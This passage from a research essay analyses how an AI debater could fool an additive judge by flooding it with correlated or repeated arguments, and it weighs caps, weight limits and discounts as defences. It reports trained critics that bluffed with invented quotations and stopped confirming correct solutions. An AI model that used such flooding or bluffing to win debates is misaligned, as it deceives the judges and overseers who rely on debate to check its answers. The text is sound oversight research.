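Checking the signals in pairs would barely help reveal the correlation, since the correlation between any two is about 0.04 if the claim is false and practically zero if it is true. The set as a whole also looks ordinary, because 5,200 is the most likely number of favourable results if the signals are independent and the claim is true.

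Someone who knew what share of claims are true could see over many cases that something was wrong, without knowing the answer to any particular case. A judge who reasons correctly has an average belief equal to that share. This judge is almost certain of the claim in 97% of cases, although only a third of such claims are true.

### Why the attack uses weak signals

Under the separate check, the sender must keep the average share of favourable signals at 50% when the claim is false. The sender can still produce a 52% share in 96% of cases and offset the excess by making every signal unfavourable in the other 4%.

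Strong signals limit the sender much more. Suppose each signal is favourable 70% of the time if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. A judge who starts from even odds sides with the claim when more than half the signals are favourable. The sender can produce such a majority in at most 60% of the cases where the claim is false, because making half the signals favourable in 60% of those cases already accounts for the full 30%.

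The additive judge expects chance variations to even out over thousands of weak signals, and so treats a small excess in one direction as conclusive. For a yes-or-no question, Levy and colleagues' proof uses m signals that each point to the right answer with probability 1/2 + 1/√m, which is 51% for 10,000 signals. As m grows, each signal becomes almost worthless on its own, but together they can still move the judge to any belief.

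The same paper considers an example in which the sender wants the receiver to be wrong whatever the truth is. The receiver starts from even odds, and the sender succeeds if the receiver ends up at least two-thirds confident of the wrong answer. One signal succeeds a third of the time. Copies of a weaker signal succeed more often, but at most half the time, because evidence for a claim has to be more common when the claim is true.

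Mixed signals get around that limit. Suppose three signals are each right two-thirds of the time. If the claim is true, the sender has all three favour it in half the cases and only one favour it in the other half. If the claim is false, the pattern is reversed. Whenever the signals disagree, the majority is wrong, so the receiver is fooled half the time. With ten signals that are each right 60% of the time, the sender can fool her two-thirds of the time, and the success rate approaches 100% as the number of signals grows. A receiver who understood the three-signal arrangement would always know the truth, because she would recognise, for example, that one signal in favour and two against meant the claim was true.

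An additive judge's error is easier to exploit than most other errors of reasoning. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2026) consider a receiver who is too cautious and moves only part of the way from her old belief to the correct new one. Suppose she starts with a 50% belief in a claim, and the sender wants to raise it as high as possible. However long the sender continues, her average belief when the claim is false cannot rise above 50%, so her average over all cases is at most 75%. The best strategy they describe raises that overall average to 63.5%. Against an additive judge, the same sender could raise it arbitrarily close to 100%.

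Independence would restrain a sender but not make them harmless. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a receiver who correctly adds up the expected values of independent parts. In one example, a buyer considers a product with two components, each equally likely to add 1 to its value or subtract 2, and buys if the expected total is at least zero. Full disclosure produces a sale 25% of the time. A seller who designs one report on both components can raise that to 75%. If two sources must report separately, without knowing each other's results, the seller's best design produces a sale 60% of the time.

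### How much of this a debater could do

Most debaters have a simpler aim than a sender who wants different beliefs in different cases. A debater who has committed to an answer wants the same verdict whether or not the answer is true. Levy and colleagues show that plain copies are then enough, and Levy and colleagues had already reported in a 2018 draft that full correlation is optimal for a sender who can only win or lose. With a prior of 1/3 and a judge who sides with the claim at 50% or above, their formula gives these results for a false claim:

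| Copies | Likelihood ratio of each | Chance of persuading the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.07 | 93% |
| 100 | 1.007 | 99.3% |

These figures assume that the sender can choose each signal's strength. If the 10,000 signals in the illustration were copies, with the same strengths as before, they would all be favourable only half the time when the claim is false. The mixture of 5,200 and 4,800 almost doubles that success rate and looks less suspicious than 10,000 signals in perfect agreement.

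Commitment is harder to carry over to debate. Each signal in the illustration passes the check only because the sender gives up 3.85% of the cases in which the claim is false. A debater rewarded for winning has no reason to do this. It would present the persuasive mixture every time, and each kind of argument would soon appear in 52% of debates about true claims and 52% of debates about false ones. A judge who repeated the check on recent debates would then find that these arguments had no strength, but a judge who set the weights once, before the debater learned to exploit them, would continue to be fooled.

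The debater also has to work with existing evidence and can't change how a dozen owners' opinions are correlated. But the debater can choose which evidence to present, and because an additive judge ignores that choice, the debater doesn't have to keep to any budget.

Correlated arguments are also easy to find. A debater looking for points in a car's favour might mention the clean seats, the folder of receipts, the polished wheels, the full tank and the seller's prompt replies. Each may be a little more common with reliable cars, and no two are alike. But they may all be there because the seller is tidy, in which case the points after the first two or three add very little evidence about the engine.

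An AI debater that writes its own arguments comes closer to designing its evidence. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) points out that convincing results from generative AI are correlated if they share a model, a shortcut or contaminated data, so the total evidence they provide levels off as more are added. Training could also lead the debater to combine arguments whose correlation no one has noticed.

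How well a judge can detect correlations from the arguments alone depends on the kind of correlation. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) broke down transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into pieces of evidence. They had an AI model label how strong each piece was and which pieces were correlated or redundant, and found high agreement between its labels and human judgements. This is encouraging for overlap that a reader can see, as when two witnesses describe the same event. Agreement is weaker evidence that a model can detect correlations the text doesn't reveal, since a human and a model could both miss them.

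### What happens when two senders compete

The sender in the theorem has no opponent. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin added one in *Polarized extremes and the confused centre* (2021), which models two political campaigns. One campaign wants voters to believe that the right policy is L, and the other wants them to believe it is R. Both campaigns know the truth, and each controls half of n outlets, such as think tanks or news sites. Each campaign can coordinate what its outlets report, but every outlet must still be right with probability p to keep its reputation. Voters initially think L and R are equally likely to be right.

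If voters understand how the reports are coordinated, competition between the campaigns fully reveals the truth. This fits Gentzkow and Kamenica's 2017 finding that competition between senders gives rational receivers more information. Voters with correlation neglect only count the reports for each side, so the campaigns compete over the count. If one campaign sent a predictable number of reports, the other could send just enough to win, so both have to make their numbers unpredictable.

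Suppose two campaigns have five outlets each, every outlet is right 70% of the time, and R is the right policy. In the only equilibrium, each campaign has zero, one, two, three or four of its outlets report R with a probability of 10% for each number, and all five with a probability of 50%. The average is 3.5 out of five, which matches the outlets' 70% accuracy. Levy and colleagues assume that a tie goes to the right policy, so the voters choose wrongly only if fewer than five of the ten reports favour R, which happens 15% of the time.

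In general, the voters are wrong with probability 2n(1 − p)²/(n + 2), which rises with the number of outlets. The next table compares this error rate with the rates when the outlets are independent and when one campaign controls them all. The rate for a single campaign is an average over cases where the truth favors the campaign and cases where it goes against it. The table uses the paper's formulas with invented numbers, and ties always go to the right policy.

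| Outlets | Accuracy of each | Wrong if independent | Wrong with one campaign | Wrong with two campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| 100 | 70% | under 0.01% | 29.4% | 17.6% |
| 10,000 | 52% | under 0.01% | 48.0% | 46.1% |

Competition always reduces the error, but the weak signals that help a lone sender also limit how much an opponent can correct. The error with two campaigns is 2(1 − p) times the error with one, so competition removes 40% of it when the outlets are right 70% of the time (p = 0.7) and only 4% when they are right 52% of the time. In the 52% case, voters could almost perfectly identify the right policy from 10,000 independent reports, but they do little better than a coin toss when two rivals each coordinate half of the reports.

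Competition also makes the voters' errors harder to detect. A lone sender shifts the voters' average belief away from the base rate, but two equally strong campaigns leave it at the base rate of 50%, just as if the voters had reasoned correctly. An observer could discover the errors only by checking individual verdicts.

These error rates don't predict how often judges of AI debates would err, because the two settings differ. The campaigns' outlets have reputations to protect, so each campaign regularly has to publish reports that help its rival, while a debater can present only its own side's arguments. The campaigns also choose their strategies simultaneously, whereas debaters can respond to what they have just heard. In both settings, though, opposed interests are not enough to make an additive judge accurate, even though they can help an unsophisticated decision-maker in Milgrom and Roberts's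 model.

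## Do human and AI judges count correlated arguments twice?

Many people count overlapping evidence more than once, even when they know exactly how it overlaps. Much less is known about AI judges, and most debate experiments have measured something else.

### Double counting in people

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an independent estimate of equal quality. One group of participants saw these four estimates, for example 12, 9, 10 and 0. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and its average with each of the other three, which in this example gives 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants could work out the original estimates from the averages, so both groups had the same information and should have answered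 7.75. Someone who averages the second set of numbers gets 9.88, because the first computer's estimate has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

The participants knew how the numbers arose, and had to calculate such averages correctly before they could take part. They had five minutes for each of ten tasks and earned more for accurate answers. In the example, the median answers were 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, always in the direction that double counting would produce. These results come from 188 people, half of whom played for triple stakes. At normal stakes, double counting cost the second group about €2.70 each, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy.

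Enke and Zimmermann score each person's neglect from 0, for correct answers, to 1, for taking all the numbers at face value. The median at normal stakes was 0.68, which means giving the first computer about half of the weight. But most people corrected for the overlap either almost completely or hardly at all. Those with better school grades and intelligence test scores tended to correct more. Higher stakes made people take longer to answer but did not reduce the neglect.

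The online appendix to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* reports several variants, which show how much the result depends on the setting. All the groups in this table saw overlapping evidence in at least some of their tasks.

| Version | People | Median neglect |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stakes | 47 | 0.68 |
| Triple stakes | 47 | 0.65 |
| Free choice of how long to read the instructions | 46 | 0.24 |
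| Different payment rule, stated prior | 48 | 0.39 |
| Two estimates, two messages | 47 | 0.00 |
| Two estimates, four messages | 47 | 0.25 |
| Overlapping and independent tasks alternate | 47 | 0.02 |
| Trading in a market, with feedback | 144 | 0.69 |

The third and fourth rows are the closest to replications. The bias appeared again but was much smaller, so 0.68 is not a reliable estimate of how strongly people in general neglect correlation.

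The comparison between the fifth and sixth rows is the most relevant to flooding. With only two estimates and two messages, double counting disappeared. Enke and Zimmermann then kept the two estimates but sent four messages: the first estimate twice, and two different mixtures of both. Average neglect rose by 0.34, even though the calculation was no harder and one of the messages was itself the correct answer. Repetition can therefore help a debater in two ways, because each copy adds weight and also makes the overlap harder to notice. Only the added weight affects an additive judge.

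Most participants could do the arithmetic once they thought about the overlap. In the alternating version, the instructions described both kinds of task and told people to pay attention to which one they were facing, and most answered correctly. A hint to think carefully about where the numbers came from worked about as well. Feedback didn't help in the market experiment, where participants learned the true value after every round and saw what they had gained or lost. They kept double counting, which made prices too high or too low.

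Numbers from computers are very different from arguments in a debate, but Enke and Zimmermann also tested real newspaper reports about German economic forecasts. One institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own. Readers' estimates again showed signs of correlation neglect.

Participants also had to estimate a quantity, for which averaging is the right method, whereas a debate judge has to choose between two answers. But averaging wouldn't protect a judge who mistakes copies for separate arguments. Suppose a judge of the first car starts from even odds and averages the shifts in log-odds instead of adding them. After the inspection and twelve copies of a favourable review, this judge gives the car a 53.6% chance of being reliable, compared with the additive judge's 86.6%. Both judges change sides at the eighth copy, because a sum and an average always have the same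 sign.

### Do people give large numbers too much weight?

Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found a case in which people do the opposite of double counting. They showed 172 people in Amsterdam and Toronto ten forecasts of a fictitious company's earnings per share, divided between two groups of analysts. One group's errors were independent, and the other's had a correlation of 0.94, 0.5 or 0.06, depending on the version of the experiment. Participants knew this. The researchers then estimated how much weight participants gave to each group's average.

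People overweighted the correlated group of forecasts when the correlation was strong or moderate and underweighted it when the correlation was weak. Correlation neglect alone can't explain the underweighting, because it would always make people overweight the correlated group. For example, with five forecasts from each group and the variances used in the experiment, the correlated group should get 28% of the weight if the correlation is 0.94 and 61% if it is 0.06. Someone who ignores the correlation gives it 65% in both cases.

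Hossain and Okui explain this with two errors. Their estimates suggest that people ignored correlation almost completely and also treated forecasts as more precise than they were, roughly as if the standard deviation were the variance. The second error makes good and bad sources look more alike, so people give the better source too little credit. In one version of their model, people who make both errors give the correlated group 53% of the weight whether the correlation is strong or weak, which is too much when it is strong and too little when it is weak.

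In the version that fits best, people also underestimate how much a group gains from its size. Results from another task suggest the same. Participants learned the average of all predictions in their session, including their own. They would have done best to adopt it, but they gave it only 74% to 81% of the weight and gave the rest to their own prediction.

This would make people harder to flood than an additive judge. If the apparent strength of a set of arguments grew with the square root of their number, a debater would need 55 copies of the review to outweigh the inspection, instead of eight. It would also weaken the attack in Levy and colleagues' theorem, which depends on the judge adding up thousands of tiny shifts. But participants never saw more than ten forecasts, which is weak evidence of how they would respond to thousands.

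The underweighting of weakly correlated forecasts is only limited reassurance. With five forecasts and a correlation of 0.06, an additive judge overstates the evidence by a factor of just 1.2, and other errors can easily hide an overstatement that small.

### Do AI judges add up evidence?

Cheng and colleagues had six language models act as the court in Old Bailey trials. The models read the evidence in three instalments and decided after each whether to convict. For trials with roughly independent pieces of evidence, Cheng and colleagues calculated what a judge would believe after correctly adding up the strengths of those pieces. The larger models' stated beliefs correlated moderately with these figures, and the smaller models' beliefs correlated less.

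So large models behave somewhat like additive judges where adding is correct. They aren't exactly additive, because the order of the evidence affected their verdicts. All the models convicted more often when the evidence most favourable to the prosecution came first. The effect persisted when the prompt told models to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

These comparisons don't show how the models treat overlapping evidence. Cheng and colleagues included correlation neglect among the rules they used to test trained models, but they were testing whether the models could imitate the error on request. A model that can do so may not make the error unprompted. A researcher could use the same trials to answer this question, because the dataset already labels which pieces of evidence overlap. They could ask a model for its belief with and without the redundant pieces and check whether those pieces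 shift the belief as much as independent pieces of the same strength.

Length complicates any test of double counting. A flood of arguments is usually long, so it might win because the judge prefers long texts, even if the judge doesn't count anything twice. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) cite Zheng and colleagues' (2023) finding that AI judges are biased towards longer answers, and consider it relevant to debates too. Padding was also one of the tactics that swayed human judges in Liu and colleagues' detective stories.

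A judge who prefers length should respond to any extra text, including a single argument told at great length, whereas a judge who double counts should respond to the number of apparently separate arguments even when the total length stays the same. The judge who double counts should also respond more to copies of a strong argument than to copies of a weak one, and should not respond to repetition of an irrelevant point if they recognize that it is irrelevant.

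### Extra speeches in debate experiments

Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak AI model judge a stronger model's answers to 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution and defended it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it handles correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised this score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 percentage points in three pairings of debater and judge. In the other two, the changes of 1.4 and −0.2 points were indistinguishable from zero.

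Removing the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement, made no measurable difference. An additive judge could produce the same result, so it doesn't show that judges ignore repetition. If both sides repeat everything they have said, an additive judge becomes more confident but reaches the same verdict, so the score doesn't change.

Consultancy is closer to a flood because only one side speaks. There, the proposer's speeches made the judge more likely to accept its solution whether or not it was correct. The speeches could include new points as well as old ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of other kinds of persuasion.

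Elasky and colleagues also found that, in the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken. They summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of verifying it. A judge who does this seems especially likely to miss that two statements rest on the same grounds, though the experiment didn't test for this. Elasky and colleagues studied only five pairings, and they regard their explanation of when debate helps as a hypothesis.

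One-sided argument can also strongly persuade people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people judged 121 claims about COVID-19, in 448 sessions with two AI debaters and 448 with a single AI consultant. In 140 of the consultant sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. After three rounds, the judge still had the right answer in only 49.3% of these sessions. Across all sessions, judges' final accuracy was 70.1% with two debaters and 60.0% with a consultant.

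Judges were overconfident after both, especially when they were more than 80% sure. Double counting would produce overconfidence, but so would many other errors. The experiment couldn't isolate double counting, because every session had three rounds and the instructions warned the debaters not to repeat themselves.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, come closer to a useful measure. They argue that a protocol should make honesty pay, and that the judge's accuracy doesn't always show whether it does. Their agent score difference compares two debates in which the same AI system argues for different answers:

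agent score difference = log(judge's belief in the true answer when the system argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when the system argues for that)

If the judge's belief is 80% in the first debate and 60% in the second, the agent score difference is 0.29. A positive difference means the system does better by arguing for the truth. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the transcript is the same whichever one is under test, so the agent score difference is the judge's log-odds for the true answer.

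Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared debates of two and four turns on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, stronger models as debaters, and a word limit on each argument. The extra turns had no significant effect. They reported scores based on squared errors, which their formula converts into average beliefs. In simultaneous debates, the judge's average belief in the true answer was 84.6% with two turns and 85.6% with four, compared with 80.9% without any debate.

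This is at most weak evidence against double counting. A judge's belief should become more extreme if it counts everything twice, but the debate had moved the judge only slightly before the extra turns. By a rough calculation from these averages, the average would have risen to only 87.7% if the extra turns had merely repeated the earlier ones and the judge had counted them in full. That would be hard to distinguish from 85.6% with 100 questions. Both sides also got the extra turns, so neither could flood the other.

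### The missing experiment

None of these experiments trained or prompted a debater to submit near-duplicates to a judge that adds scores. Such an experiment would need questions for which the researchers know how strongly the evidence supports each answer. They could generate case files like those in the car example, using a program that sets whether a car is reliable, draws the evidence at fixed rates, and records which pieces share a source.

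The honest debater would present the same evidence in every debate, and only the dishonest debater's arguments would change. The next table shows four arms of the experiment for an unreliable car. The honest debater presents the inspection, and the dishonest one presents favourable reviews. The entries are agent score differences, calculated for illustration from the strengths used earlier.

| Dishonest debater presents | Careful judge | Additive judge | Careful judge who also likes long texts |
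|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| One review, padded to twelve times the length | 2.59 | 2.59 | below 2.59 |
| Twelve rewordings of one review | 2.59 | −1.87 | as with padding |
| Twelve reviews by separate owners | −1.87 | −1.87 | below −1.87 |

The padded review measures the effect of length alone. If twelve rewordings lower the score more than padding does, the judge is double counting. The last arm checks that the judge gives proper weight to independent evidence. In this arm, the evidence does point to the wrong answer, and a careful judge should follow it. A judge who ignored the number of arguments altogether would resist the rewordings but fail this check.

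Each arm should use two kinds of AI judge. In the first, a model rates each argument separately and a program adds the ratings. This judge will double count unless the model rates restatements lower, which it can do only if it sees the earlier arguments. In the second, the same model reads the whole debate and states a probability. This would show whether AI judges double count when they haven't been told to add. Human judges could read the same debates.

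The attack would count as successful if the agent score difference were positive with the padded review and negative with the twelve rewordings. A debater would then score higher by defending the false answer, and length couldn't explain why. Double counting that lowered the score difference without making it negative would still be worth reporting, since more copies might make it negative. The researchers should also report how often the dishonest debater wins. They would need about 250 debates in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 15% to 25%.

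Prompting a debater to repeat itself would show whether the judge has this weakness, but not whether training would lead a debater to exploit it. To test the second, the researchers would have to reward a debater for winning, without mentioning repetition, and track the share of near-duplicates among its arguments during training. A control group could train against a judge that counts each source only once. If near-duplicates became more common only with the additive judge, while the agent score difference fell, the debater would have learned to flood.

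Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at a protocol's worst scores as well as its average. In this experiment, the worst scores would probably come from questions where the honest debater has only slightly more evidence than the opponent, because a few copies would then be enough to change the verdict.

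## Would limits on the number or weight of arguments stop flooding?

The simplest fixes still have the judge add up evidence but restrict what goes into the sum. A designer could limit how many arguments each debater may make, limit how much one argument may count, or give later arguments less weight. A short program could apply these rules using only the number of arguments and the strength the judge gives each one, without anyone comparing what the arguments say.

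This is also why no such rule can work in every case. Suppose a debater presents two favourable reviews of a car, and the judge correctly rates each at 1.5 to 1 on its own. Together they are worth 2.25 to 1 if they come from two owners who have never met, but only 1.5 to 1 if both reword the same press release. The rule starts from the same two numbers in both cases, so it produces the same total, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

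A compromise between treating arguments as independent and treating them as copies reduces the judge's largest possible error, but that error can still be large when there are many arguments. Twelve such reviews should multiply the odds by 130 if they are independent and by 1.5 if they are copies. A judge who multiplies the odds by 14, the midpoint in log-odds, is off by a factor of 9.3 in either case.

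*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies how a judge should act when they know the strength of each source but not how the sources are correlated. It looks for the strategy that does best under the worst possible correlation. In its example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% and 90% respectively. Nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together. Treating everyone who coughs has an average value of 8.5 whatever the correlation, and no strategy that also uses fever can guarantee more.

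With the same figures, a doctor who adds up the evidence would treat everyone except patients with a fever and no cough. This policy has an average value of 8.75 if the symptoms are conditionally independent, but only 7.5 under the worst correlation.

De Oliveira and colleagues prove that, with two possible states of the world and two possible decisions, relying on the single best source is always among the safest strategies. If one source is clearly the best, it is the only safest strategy. With more decisions, the safest strategy may need more sources, but never more than the number of decisions minus one. Nobody can flood a judge who relies on the best source to pick between two answers, but this judge also learns nothing from eleven of the twelve owners who have never met.

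### Argument caps

An argument cap is a milder form of this caution. In the flooded car example, where one inspection counts 20 to 1 against the car, the eighth copied review changes the verdict, so the cap must be seven arguments per debater or fewer to prevent the change. Even with a cap of seven, the judge's probability is far too high, giving the car a 46.1% chance of being reliable instead of 7.0%.

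The designer has to choose the cap before anyone knows how strong the arguments will be. If the inspection counted only 5 to 1 against the car, four copied reviews would outweigh it, so the highest safe cap would be three. If the inspection kept its strength but each review were worth 2 to 1, the highest safe cap would be four.

A safe cap also causes errors when the reviews are genuine. If twelve separate owners wrote them, the correct probability is 86.6%, but a cap of seven keeps the judge at 46.1%, so it reaches the wrong verdict. The additive judge cannot be right about both sets of reviews, because the cap holds both at the same probability.

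### An example that no cap can save

Suppose an honest debater argues that a third car is reliable and has thirty independent points in its favour, each worth 1.2 to 1. The dishonest debater has one point against the car, worth 1.5 to 1, and can reword it as often as the rules allow. The odds start even. The thirty points multiply to about 237 to 1, and dividing by 1.5 for the opposing point leaves odds of about 158 to 1 that the car is reliable.

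The additive judge sides with the dishonest debater under every cap. The last two columns of this illustration show how much of the judge's error, in log-odds, comes from the honest debater's omitted points and how much comes from counting copies.

| Cap per debater | Judge's odds for the dishonest debater | Error from omitted evidence | Error from double counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 5.29 | 0 |
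| 5 | 3.05 to 1 | 4.56 | 1.62 |
| 30 | about 808 to 1 | 0 | 11.76 |

A cap of one turn prevents all repetition, but the judge then hears only one of the thirty points. Each additional turn reduces the first kind of error by 0.18, because the honest debater can present another point, but increases the second kind by 0.41, because the dishonest debater can add another copy. Raising the cap therefore increases the total error from the start, and increases it faster above thirty, when the honest debater has no new points left.

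In any debate that starts from even odds, an honest debater who presents the strongest arguments first has to move on to weaker ones, so their average strength stays the same or falls. A debater who keeps repeating one argument has a constant average. If that argument is stronger than any the honest debater has, the repeater wins under every cap. Otherwise, some caps may work, but if one fails, every higher cap fails too. The tightest cap is therefore the safest against repetition, but it reduces the debate to a comparison of each side's strongest argument.

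Caps reduce accuracy less when a few considerations largely determine the answer. Kovařík and Carey analyse a version of feature debate in which each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. They assume that each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and that the judge reasons correctly about how the features are related. With N arguments from each side, the error is then at most 1/2^√N of the answer's full range, with √N rounded down. That limit is an eighth of the range with nine arguments per side and a thirty-second with 25. The thirty equal points are far from meeting the first assumption, because each matters as much as the others.

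### Word limits in practice

Debate experiments often have caps, though usually for reasons other than preventing flooding. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* limits debaters to 100 words per turn to keep human judges attentive. A debater's three turns still have room for thirty claims of ten words each.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides better evidence of what limits do during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one AI model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which they did not train, judged whether each final answer was correct, and the critic's reward increased with how often the judge rejected the answer. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues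 attribute this to the judge's preference for long texts.

Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than when the solver trained without a critic, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. The three limits gave similar results. They still see the limits as a drawback, because a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error.

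These runs support limits on length more than limits on the number of arguments. They don't show whether the long critiques won through repetition, many separate complaints or length alone. The instructions also told the critic to make a single decisive point and then stop, which is in effect a limit of one argument. That suits mathematics, where one error can invalidate a solution, but not a debate where the case for a car's reliability rests on thirty small indications, none of them decisive.

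The critics also adapted. Some of their complaints identified steps that the solver had skipped, but others were quibbles about the problem's wording. When allowed 150 words, critics used bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic relied mainly on bluffs, including invented quotations. A shorter critique has less room for repetition but still enough for a bluff.

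Limiting turns can also do harm. With the weakened judge, letting the solver reply to the critic kept the judge more reliable and improved the solver's accuracy. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, the extra turn gave no advantage.

The critic's instructions also told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded for getting solutions rejected. A critic could learn to ignore a cap in its instructions in the same way, so a designer would do better to enforce the cap through the reward or by cutting off text that exceeds it.

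### What counts as one argument?

A cap must specify what it counts, because a limit of seven arguments doesn't stop a debater from citing two reviews in each. Four arguments that each cite two copied reviews contain eight copies in total, which is enough to outweigh the inspection if the judge adds up the reviews inside each argument.

The honest debater in the thirty-point example has an even stronger reason to bundle. Under a cap of one, a single point is worth 1.2 to 1, but all thirty presented as one argument are worth 237 to 1. The judge should accept the bundle because the points are independent. But if the dishonest debater also bundles thirty restatements into one argument, a judge who adds up the evidence inside the bundle values them at about 192,000 to 1. The judge then ends up at 808 to 1 in the dishonest debater's favor, the same as with a cap of thirty.

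A judge could instead rate each bundle as a whole. This would work if the judge noticed that the thirty restatements make the same point, but it could compare arguments this way without a cap. A word limit makes large bundles harder to build, but it favours points that fit into a few words. "The seller is evasive" takes four words, while explaining why an evasive answer was reasonable might take fifty.

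### Weight limits

A limit on the weight of each argument seems to address the same problem by preventing any one argument from deciding the debate alone. This helps if the judge badly overrates an argument. Suppose the judge believes an invented quotation and rates it at 1,000 to 1. A limit of 3 to 1 would make it count no more than a good service history.

A limit on the weight of each argument is usually worse than no limit against flooding, because it weakens the strong arguments that could outweigh the flood. In the car example, a limit of 3 to 1 lowers the weight of the inspection, which was 20 to 1, but leaves each review at 1.5 to 1. Three copied reviews are then enough to change the verdict, instead of eight. With all twelve, the judge gives the car a 97.7% chance of being reliable, compared with 86.6% without the limit. The limit also distorts the judge's estimate when there are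 no copies. After hearing the inspection and one review, the judge gives the car a 33.3% chance of being reliable instead of 7.0%.

Lowering the limit on an argument's weight to 1.5 to 1 makes the mechanic's inspection count as much as an owner's opinion, so the side that makes more arguments wins.

Debaters can get around the limit by splitting one argument into several. The debater with the inspection might present the gearbox, the brakes and the rust as three findings. If these are independent and each is worth 2.7 to 1, together they restore the original 20 to 1. So the limit need not hurt an honest debater whose evidence is easy to split, but it rewards everyone for making more arguments out of the same material, which the designer wanted to discourage.

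The designer could instead limit each side's total weight. If the limit is 10 to 1, the twelve copied reviews and the inspection both reach it, and the judge ends at 50%. The third car's thirty points also end in a draw if the dishonest debater makes at least six copies. A flood can then no longer beat an opponent who reaches the limit, but it can still turn that opponent's deserved win into a draw.

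A weight limit for each source is more promising. Suppose all arguments that rest on one source can together count only as much as the strongest of them. The twelve copied reviews are then worth 1.5 to 1, and the judge reaches the correct 7.0%. In the thirty-point example, the judge reaches the correct 158 to 1 in the honest debater's favour. The rule can do this because it takes into account where each argument comes from, which the strengths don't show.

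Someone still has to supply that information, and deciding which arguments form a cluster is difficult enough to need its own treatment. Debaters will prefer evidence whose common source is hard to see. The limit can also be too strict. One service record might list thirty unrelated repairs, each a separate indication of the car's condition, but they would count as one because they share a source.

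### Minimum strengths

The judge could also ignore arguments below a minimum strength. A minimum of 1.1 to 1 would exclude the hundred irrelevant points that the judge overrates at 1.05 to 1, as well as the 10,000 signals at 1.04 to 1 in the illustration of Levy and colleagues' theorem.

A debater can respond to this by bundling too. Two irrelevant points presented together come to 1.1025 to 1, just above the minimum, so fifty pairs have the same total effect as the hundred separate points. If the judge rates pairs more sceptically than single points, the debater can try groups of three.

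Requiring each argument to be strong evidence limits a sender who controls how arguments are correlated, but the minimum strength has to be high before this helps much. If arguments are equally reliable whether the claim is true or false, a minimum likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1 still lets the sender produce a false majority in up to 80% of the cases where the claim is false. A minimum of 3 to 1 lowers that limit to 50%.

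A minimum that high would exclude most ordinary evidence about a used car. Even a minimum of 1.25 to 1 removes all thirty of the honest debater's points but keeps the dishonest debater's repeated point.

### Discounts on later arguments

A designer could instead let every argument count but give each one less weight than the last. For example, each debater's first argument could count in full, the second at half its strength in log-odds, the third at a quarter, and so on. Any number of equally strong arguments from one debater would then total less than twice the strength of the first.

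This rule works very well against the copied reviews. Together they can never be worth more than 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, so the judge gives the car at most a 10.1% chance of being reliable, close to the correct 7.0%. But the same rule also reduces the combined weight of the thirty honest points, which was 237 to 1, to less than 1.44 to 1. With enough copies, the dishonest debater wins that debate by about 1.56 to 1.

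For a gentler discount on equally strong arguments, the judge could assume that any two have a correlation of, say, 0.1 and apply the formula for the effective number of arguments. The next table compares several choices.

| Rule | Twelve copied reviews | Thirty independent points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1.5 to 1 | 237 to 1 |
| No discount | 130 to 1 | 237 to 1 |
| Assume a correlation of 0.1 | 10.1 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
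| Halve each successive argument | 2.25 to 1 | 1.44 to 1 |
| Count only the first argument | 1.5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

Each discount is a guess, made before the debate, about how correlated the arguments will be, and it applies to all of them. Halving keeps the effective number of equal arguments below two, the same ceiling as a correlation of 0.5 in the Gaussian case. If a designer knows from experience how much arguments on a subject tend to overlap, a matching discount may work much better than plain addition. It will still give too little weight to debaters whose evidence is unusually independent and too much to those who repeat themselves.

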